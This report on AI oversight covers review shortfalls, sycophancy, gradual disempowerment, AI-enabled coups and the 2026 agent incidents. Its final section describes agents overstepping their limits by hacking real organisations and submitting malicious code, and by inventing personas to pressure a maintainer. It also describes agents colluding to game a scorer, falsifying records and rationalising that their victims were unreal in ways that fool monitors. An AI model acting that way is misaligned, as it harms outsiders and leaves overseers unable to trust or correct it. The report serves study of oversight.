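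He and colleagues compared code changes by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to get a human reviewer, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. This contradicts the explanation that automation bias would suggest, that reviewers had come to trust AI-written code and stopped checking it. Reviewers ran out of time to check all kinds of changes, whether or not AI wrote them.

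*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found less review of AI-written changes across 224 organisations that publish AI code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very prolific people. For "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

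The missing review did little harm by the measures He and colleagues had. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about faults that take years to appear or about whether anyone at the company still understands the code. The study also doesn't establish exactly how much of the extra output AI caused. He and colleagues' cautious estimate of the gain from each developer's own use is about 1.5 times, and they consider the company unusually favourable to AI.

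Both studies count approvals, which come at the end of the work. They provide less information about how often people interrupt an agent partway through and redirect it. Those interruptions might matter more when an agent acts before anyone reads its draft, for example by emailing a landlord.

### When the AI also supplies the facts

A code reviewer can at least open the code, but someone who asks an AI system for advice may depend on the same system for the facts they need to judge that advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

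In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mostly measures a conversation's potential to push someone in one of these directions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe.

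Roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. The most common route was flattery. Users brought a suspicion, such as that relatives were spying on them, and the AI emphatically confirmed it and kept doing so as the story grew. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way they seemed to regret, such as sending a message the AI had written and later feeling that it wasn't them.

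These rates are low, but they probably understate actual harm, because people who regret following advice don't always return to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues calculate that 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development.

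In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got more thumbs-up than average. These conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who was leaving ratings. If users like being misled, their approval is a poor check on the system, and a developer who trains on it could make the problem worse.

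I would be careful about applying this to offices, since these were private users of a chatbot and a clerk has colleagues and a rulebook. The mechanism could still apply, though. If a clerk half suspects a tenant of lying and asks the agent for its opinion, it may repeat her suspicion with more confidence than she had. She will then feel better informed even though her review has become less useful.

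Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who can use satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. But losing skill does matter for clerks who review an agent's decisions on claims, because once they no longer decide claims themselves, they will gradually become less able to notice when the agent decides one badly.

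### Letting AI do the checking

Institutions could use AI to check AI. An AI reviewer can read all 2,400 refusals on the day the agent writes them, without getting bored, and has no promotion to lose by objecting. This addresses the shortage of time and the fear of saying no, the two problems human reviewers find hardest to overcome. An AI reviewer can also be good at the work. The one in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat.

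Institutions are already doing this, as the 84% in the table shows. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of about a thousand developers, 79% used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review of it, and 89% said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Checking takes time, however, and the survey found no evidence that AI review eliminates the problem of volume.

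The reply is weakest where the supervisor has the same faults as the system it supervises. Suppose the benefits agent makes nine mistakes in 300 claims, and an AI reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the agent's, about one mistake a day gets through. Now suppose the reviewer runs on the same model, and half of the agent's mistakes come from a misreading of the law that they share. The reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the others, so about five a day get through.

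| Mistakes per day that get through | One AI reviewer | Two AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' faults are independent of the agent's | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Half the agent's mistakes come from a fault all of them share | 5.0 | 4.5 |

A second reviewer helps a great deal in the first row and hardly at all in the second. The numbers are invented, and how far real models share faults would have to be measured. Human colleagues share faults too, especially if the same person trained them. But if an office buys its agent and its reviewer from one supplier, the reviewer may miss the agent's mistakes because it has the same faults. Choosing different suppliers should help, though perhaps less than expected if both trained their models on similar text.

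*Who's in Charge?* has a version of this problem, because one Claude model rated conversations with other Claude models. If Claude models tend not to notice flattery, the rater may have missed some of it. The researchers compared its ratings with people's, and more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since two people choosing levels at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. The researchers were still right to compare the ratings with human judgment, and an office would have to do the same with its own AI reviewer.

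The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch frontier models doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned of this in May. Language models are now commonly used as monitors, so the trend affects AI supervisors as well as human ones.

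### What more reviewers can fix

Much of what has gone wrong so far comes from a shortage of reviewers, which random sampling can partly remedy. Suppose 3% of the agent's decisions are wrong and a careful reader recognises a wrong one with probability 0.9. Each file picked at random then has a 2.7% chance of exposing a mistake. After *n* files, the chance of having found at least one is 1 − 0.973ⁿ, which passes 95% at 110 files. The office needs about the same number whether it decides 3,000 claims or 3 million. Sampling won't find every family that was wrongly refused, but a manager can use it to learn that something is wrong and, given the authority, pause the agent and deal with the problem.

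Reviewers' lack of time, lack of authority and fear of objecting are old problems, now at a larger scale. Tribunal members repeatedly found the fault in Robodebt and overturned its debts, but the department was free to ignore their findings. Adding more members would not have fixed that. It needed a political remedy, as it would with or without AI.

The sampling calculation no longer holds when the files mislead the people who read them. If the agent's letters and summaries make a wrongful refusal look as if the applicant lost interest, a reader might recognise only one in ten such refusals, and the office would then need to read about 1,000 files. If the files contain no trace of the real reason, reading more of them will not help, and the risk is then different in kind by the test used throughout this report.

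Officials can mislead reviewers too, as the Ombudsman discovered. But Robodebt left a great deal of evidence that its defenders did not control. Holmes obtained over 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses. The fault also lay in a single rule, so anyone who knew the rule could see that it was wrong without opening a file. The commission recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, which would probably have been enough for a program that averages incomes. But an expert who received all of the benefits agent's code would not find an instruction to wear applicants down with requests for documents, because nobody wrote one.

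When an office uses an agent, its ability to check decisions depends a good deal on whether it keeps records that the agent doesn't write. One of the incidents of 2026 already involved falsified records. Bank statements, the landlord's own copy of the lease or a phone call to the family would be enough to check the agent's account. These checks take more work than reading the agent's summary, so an office under pressure will be tempted to drop them.

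The institute's finding raises a problem that the department's old program didn't have, because averaging was as easy to check in 2019 as in 2015. If newer models are harder to check, the 0.9 in the calculation could fall each time the office upgrades its agent, while the reviewers follow the same procedure and notice no difference. The office could test for this by planting wrong decisions among the real ones after every upgrade and counting how many its reviewers catch, although staff can only plant the kinds of mistake they have already thought of.

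## What happens when institutions no longer need people?

Suppose the benefits office fixes everything that could go wrong with its AI agent. The agent follows the rulebook, keeps honest records and stops when the manager tells it to. Then the legislature halves housing support to pay for something else, and the agent applies the cut to every household overnight, as the law requires.

When tenants faced cuts in the past, they were protected partly because other people needed them. Employers complained when their staff could no longer afford to live nearby, and unions threatened to strike. Clerks could delay the cuts, and ministers could not be sure the police would clear a square full of people much like themselves. If machines do the clerks' work, the tenants' work and the policing, those pressures disappear, even though every machine still follows its instructions. The tenants would still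 have their votes, but people who hold the third view, that the new danger comes when institutions stop needing people, doubt that votes would protect them much without those other pressures.

### Two stories without a rebellion

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, told an early version of this story in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. It extends the problem behind Goodhart's law to whole institutions. Christiano expected AI to become very good at hitting targets such as reported crime and profits, which would widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Police would create a false sense of security, companies would profit by manipulating customers, and advisers would persuade well-meaning investors that they had done good. People's reasoning would gradually become too weak to steer any of this. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The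 essay's other story, about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, is closer to the discontinuity view.

In 2021 Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a scenario he called a "production web". Companies buy software that can do a manager's job, and those that replace their managers with it grow faster than the rest. Soon automated mines, factories, hauliers and banks trade mostly with one another. Boards and regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, but the profits look excellent. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. Critch wanted readers to stop looking for a single machine that went wrong. No company in the web could stop the process alone, and the car makers in Stross's talk were in the same position.

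In both stories, institutions that used to serve people fairly well stop doing so. Neither story explains in much detail why the institutions served people in the first place.

### Why institutions serve people at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. They observe that these three systems mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people act deliberately to keep them that way, such as by voting, striking and boycotting. But the systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence probably matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an institution without it.

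| Institutions need people as | What that has meant | What could change if AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | About 60% of US national income pays for labour | Money no longer flows mainly to workers |
| Consumers | Household spending is about 70% of the US economy, so companies make what households want | Companies sell more to each other and to AI operations |
| Taxpayers | States gain from schools and from a productive population | Revenue comes from AI profits |
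| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, and their families live among everyone else | Machines watch crowds and control them |
| Officials and judges | They use discretion when a rule produces a cruel result | Machines apply the rules, and may write rules that people can't follow |

If AI takes over these roles, both kinds of protection weaken. Workers can't exert pressure by striking if their labor isn't needed, and institutions can function well even when people do badly. Where institutions already reward harm, as when an addictive product outsells a healthy one, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. When people lose influence in one system, they then lose it in the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to control resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

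Each manager who replaces people with AI may have a sensible reason. A company that insists on human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for software. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to take, so employers have fewer people to hire and rely more on the machines.

At first, households could get richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose households spend 70 of every 100 units in an economy. AI makes the economy ten times larger, and household spending doubles to 140. Everyone can buy twice as much, but households now account for 14% of the economy, so companies have more reason to build for the buyers who make up the other 86%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI operations outbid households for necessities. If the price of land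 and electricity triples while household spending doubles, households can afford a third less of both. People might not see this coming from their wages, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

This argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all the work people do, whereas earlier machines took over only particular tasks. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will move into controlling AI, employers will still need them and most of the argument fails. The two camps can therefore settle part of their dispute by watching whether people whose job is to check machines keep any bargaining power.

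### What a strike is worth

Citizens can lose leverage over a state that relies less on taxing their work, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a government collects and spends 100 units a month, 60 of which come from taxes on labour. A general strike threatens 60% of its revenue. If AI profits gradually replace wages until taxes on labour bring in only 5 of the 100 units, the same strike threatens 5%.

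How long each side can hold out matters too. With savings of 180 units, the government could cover the missing revenue for three months in the first case and three years in the second. Strikers with enough food and money for four months would outlast the government in the first case but not in the second.

A real general strike would hurt today's government more than this, because it would also stop trains, hospitals and the sales that other taxes depend on. An automated country would keep running, so people would lose more leverage than the fall from 60% to 5% suggests. But governments also respond to people for reasons other than revenue, and countries funded by oil give some idea of how strong those reasons are.

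Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies mainly on outside income such as oil money. Such a government has less need to tax its people, who in turn take less part in politics, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The Gulf monarchies fit this description well. South Korea and Taiwan had no oil wealth, and their authoritarian governments needed educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped both countries become democracies within two generations.

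Some resource-rich countries have nevertheless sustained democracy for decades. Norway introduced universal suffrage more than fifty years before it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Venezuela held competitive elections for decades after 1958 while oil paid for much of its budget, although its democracy later collapsed. Botswana depends heavily on diamonds, and in 2024 its voters removed a party that had governed since independence in 1966. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that oil did not generally make them less democratic.

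Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for them if they exist before the money arrives, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies. But Norway still needs teachers, soldiers, tax inspectors and oil workers, as does Saudi Arabia. Oil weakens only one of the ties in the table, so neither the Gulf states nor the exceptions can show what would happen if all the ties disappeared at once.

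### How one loss causes another

The state steps in when a company poisons a river, but it might not do the same if the economy stopped serving people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A richer and more automated industry could do the same to protect its right to automate.

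The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but this may still weaken people's position with the state. They would be relying on its payments without contributing revenue it needs. Payments that depend on the state's goodwill are better than none, and a constitution might protect them, but they give people no bargaining power.

The claim about culture is harder to assess. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can produce and pass on ideas by themselves, that limit no longer holds. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later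 models. Models from other companies can now adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney illustrates how easily machines can reproduce an idea, but people did nearly all the spreading because they found it entertaining, and it did little harm.

### When a few people no longer need the many

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seek power, but institutions that no longer need people would also make it easier for someone to seize it. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep public services running and broadcasters to announce it, and any of them may refuse.

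Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, or a small group could keep the most useful capabilities to itself. A shorter post on the same report, *AI-enabled coups*, compares this danger with an AI takeover, in which a misaligned superhuman system seizes power for itself rather than for a small group that controls it. Training AI to obey reliably would help prevent a takeover but could make a coup easier. Such a coup is probably the clearest example of how people could lose control of an institution because its AI systems work properly.

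This could happen without anyone breaking the law. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, described a milder version in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue, and the candidate who promises the best material benefits wins. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes, but voters are getting rich and don't mind.

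Power is already unequal, but it is far from extremely concentrated. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. It also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, Hadshar's research organisation. Of the routes it compares, the two most likely are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming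 too powerful and stop it.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both are true, this danger would make up about 12 percentage points of their overall forecast. The ranges are wide, and nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Small changes in such inputs can have large effects. A route that requires three steps has a 12.5% chance if each step has a 50% chance, but nearly 22% if each has a 60% chance. The ranking of the routes is therefore more useful than the total, since it suggests watching governments at least as closely as companies.

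In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) is more worried about companies. She expects that every army will eventually depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI, and considers this dependence precarious even if no system is misaligned. When she wrote in June, the leading companies were within a few months of each other, so none had much of an advantage. That could change if AI research speeds up enough for one to pull ahead.

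An episode from the same month favours the lower estimate for companies. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky recounts this in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), which summarises Gunitsky's article with the security expert Bruce Schneier.

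Gunitsky writes mainly about autocrats, who have always had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general who can win a war can also stage a coup. AI seems to offer both loyalty and competence. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said with satisfaction that some of its presenters are AI-generated. Such presenters can't protest on air, as a Russian television employee did in 2022 by running into a live broadcast with an anti-war sign.

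Gunitsky and Schneier think the plan will fail because rulers will still need engineers to build and maintain the machines. A ruler can't judge these engineers' work, and they decide which warnings the ruler sees. After specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered technology workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from military service. Officials can also resist. A Chinese system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

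These examples show that autocrats still need people in 2026. They are less reassuring about the future, because a ruler who needs only fifty engineers has to please only those fifty. If a ruler spends a billion dollars on keeping a million supporters loyal, each gets $1,000, so the ruler might do better to build hospitals they can all use. Split among fifty engineers, the same money comes to $20 million each, and the ruler has less reason to build hospitals for everyone else. Gunitsky also assumes that AI will need human maintainers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who disagrees.

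### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed case against accounts of gradual disempowerment. He argues that they treat technology as the driver of history and people as passive. He also argues that they describe how each loss of human influence leads to another, but leave out processes that would slow or reverse the losses.

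One missing process is organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He can imagine politics splitting between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced.

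Countries also differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly than either does. So Jedlička expects their paths to diverge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent". Jedlička also thinks that people will react to what they believe is coming, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly before that AI exists.

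This critique seriously weakens any claim that disempowerment is the default everywhere. But Jedlička neither shows nor claims that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and several of his alternatives involve violent conflict. Kulveit and colleagues also have a partial reply, that countries that hold back may lose ground to those that don't.

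The screenwriters won because studios needed scripts and could not get good enough ones elsewhere, which may not always be true. If bargaining power comes from being needed, people who want to limit automation should act while employers and governments still need them. If they wait until the harm is obvious, a strike may hurt only the strikers.

Voters could impose such limits now, and the AI industry's spending has not guaranteed the result the industry wants. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that may spend unlimited sums), started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. Less than three weeks before the November 2026 elections, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the super PAC had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become a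 major force.

Pensioners are a better test of whether votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. They can't strike, most pay little tax on wages, and armies don't recruit them. Yet governments in rich democracies treat them rather well, because they vote in large numbers and the law protects their pensions. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar comparison in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy run by simulated minds. He argued that the minds probably wouldn't seize humans' property, just as workers today don't seize retired people's savings, because doing so would threaten the rules that protect everyone's property.

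This is a good argument, and Kulveit and colleagues give it too little weight. Its weakness is that today's pensioners have allies in their children and grandchildren, who work, police the streets and expect to retire themselves. A whole population of pensioners would have no such allies. Many people also own little beyond their home, and some don't own that, so rules that protect shareholders would do little or nothing for them. Public funds like Norway's could spread ownership more widely, but governments would have to set them up before wages fell, and citizens would then have to stop later governments from raiding them.

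People could also use AI to defend themselves. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page suggests that citizens could have agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which few people have the time or expertise to do now. At the benefits office, a tenant's agent could read the rulebook, spot an unlawful refusal and file an appeal within minutes. This would greatly help people who don't know how to use their rights, but not the tenants whose support the legislature had lawfully halved. They already know what happened and need a way to make the legislature care. Page is hopeful, but he also describes a scenario in which AI helps a state watch everyone, as in George Orwell's *1984*.

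### Who owns the machines

A tenant's agent also belongs to someone, usually a large company that can change its behaviour or switch it off. The historian Jill Lepore, whose book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* came out in August 2026, considers this kind of ownership the real problem, and one that predates AI agents. In an interview with Kane in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she defines the Artificial State as both a fantasy and something people are now building. In it, machines govern people without their consent, corporations own the machines, and unelected people own the corporations.

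Lepore accepts computers in government. American officials have counted the census with tabulating machines since the late nineteenth century and issued social security numbers since the 1930s, and she thinks such tools help a society function. She dates the change to the start of this century, when a Silicon Valley belief that laws should not apply online shaped the internet, then social media and now AI. Campaigns had already begun using mechanised voter data in the late 1950s. According to Simon (2026), in *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she sees a slippery slope from there to replacing conversations with constituents altogether.

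Like Kulveit and colleagues, Lepore worries about people becoming superfluous. She takes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt the idea that totalitarianism and automation both make them so. But Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with no human holding power, while Lepore holds that a few billionaires are steering it. In a passage quoted in Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she calls them "merchant princes". She grants that recent technology does some good but judges its effects on democratic politics "almost wholly malign".

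On Lepore's account, citizens lost influence over the past twenty-five years. Yet throughout that time, technology companies needed workers, customers and advertisers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If she is right, this calls the argument about dependence into question, because being needed may protect people from starvation or massacre better than it protects their say in public life. A country could also keep all its jobs and still have much of its politics run through privately owned machines.

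Her account explains harm by public institutions less well. Robodebt was a government scheme, and ministers who answered to voters defended it. Breaking up technology companies would not have stopped Robodebt, and it would not stop a legislature from using an obedient AI agent to cut support for people the legislature no longer needs.

The remedies differ as well. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and they say nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process. Lepore puts more faith in ordinary politics. She points to a growing backlash against technology companies, including local fights over data centres and New York's data centre moratorium law. Those campaigns can work because a data centre needs land, electricity and planning permission, which gives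 nearby residents some bargaining power even if its owner never employs them.

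## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026 several AI agents did things that nobody had told them to do. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. They were working for the companies that built them or for official testers, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. These incidents raise a different concern from the fear that institutions will stop needing people, which mostly assumes machines that do as they are told.

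### A message board nobody had set up

ExploitGym is a test in which each agent gets a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof that the attack worked. On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on it, each of which was supposed to work alone. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag.

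One agent with an impossible task found a place to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were replying. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research reconstructed what followed. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

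Soon after the message board appeared, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had found the flag by the wrong route. They set out to fool this scorer, and searched Hugging Face's private data mainly for clues about how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had on the first night.

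Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. An AI system sorted these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully.

The agents divided the labour much as a company would. An agent with a large budget of computing time took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and handed out hundreds of assignments. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents specialised in one part of the attack, while others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Recruiters sometimes pressed hard. One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to end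 its run for an experiment but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it, which looks like a small-scale version of the same behavior.

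Agents refused in a few cases. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher about a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The veto held, although it came from one of the leading attackers.

No agent told a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, each the record of one agent's work, and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead. If each of 1,200 human employees independently had even a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. People in an office are partly independent,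 but about 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased research model.

The agents did little to resist the end of the attack. Most of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those agents noticed that they had lost access, and one decided to wait for the service to recover.

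### Who checked the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with good access by industry standards, but their account is incomplete. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July and excluded message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after the period ended. The investigators could not question the research model that did most of the damage. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so they can describe what the agents did much better than they can explain it.

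Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than the three people investigating collusion among the AI agents could read. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents on the board. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. An office that buys its agent and its reviewer from one supplier has the same problem.

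Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to deceive the scorer. Every falsification the investigators found was obviously a test, but they acknowledge that a subtle one would have been harder to find.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their worry is a reason to want investigators who don't need a company's invitation.

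### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident two weeks later, while testing seven models on a simulated computer network where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

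One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions in a single long effort. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

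AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, to see what the models could do at their most capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction.

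The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and staff took about three days to notice them. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. In terms of the earlier model of speed, most of the delay was in detection.

### Telling the agent that the victim was real

One defence of Mythos 5 is that it thought the incident was an exercise, since it was in a test and referred to the people it targeted as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this defence for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation.

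Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

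A specific prohibition also worked best in Köbis and colleagues' die game. In the replay, a plain order stopped most of the attacks, which is fairly encouraging for managers, though they have to think of the order first. The models' good answers about ethics did not reliably predict their conduct. Six of the seven often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

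Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning", a term for believing what is convenient.

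That term may imply that the model has more of an inner life than the evidence requires. Archer and Suhendra could say that the summary set up a story about an attack and the model continued it. On either account, overseers face the same problem, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning finds a calm explanation of why no real person is involved. Järviniemi and colleagues note that for this reason Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's earlier incidents.

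The replay has weak points. It put the limits in the agent's own summary, but an operator would normally put them in the instructions, where a model may give them more weight. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the results because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Claude models, but part of the improvement may have come from noticing that it was being tested.

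### What Anthropic found when it looked

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes one case. Mythos 5 noted that if the internet was real, its next step would be a real attack and "not okay", but it concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Its software ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

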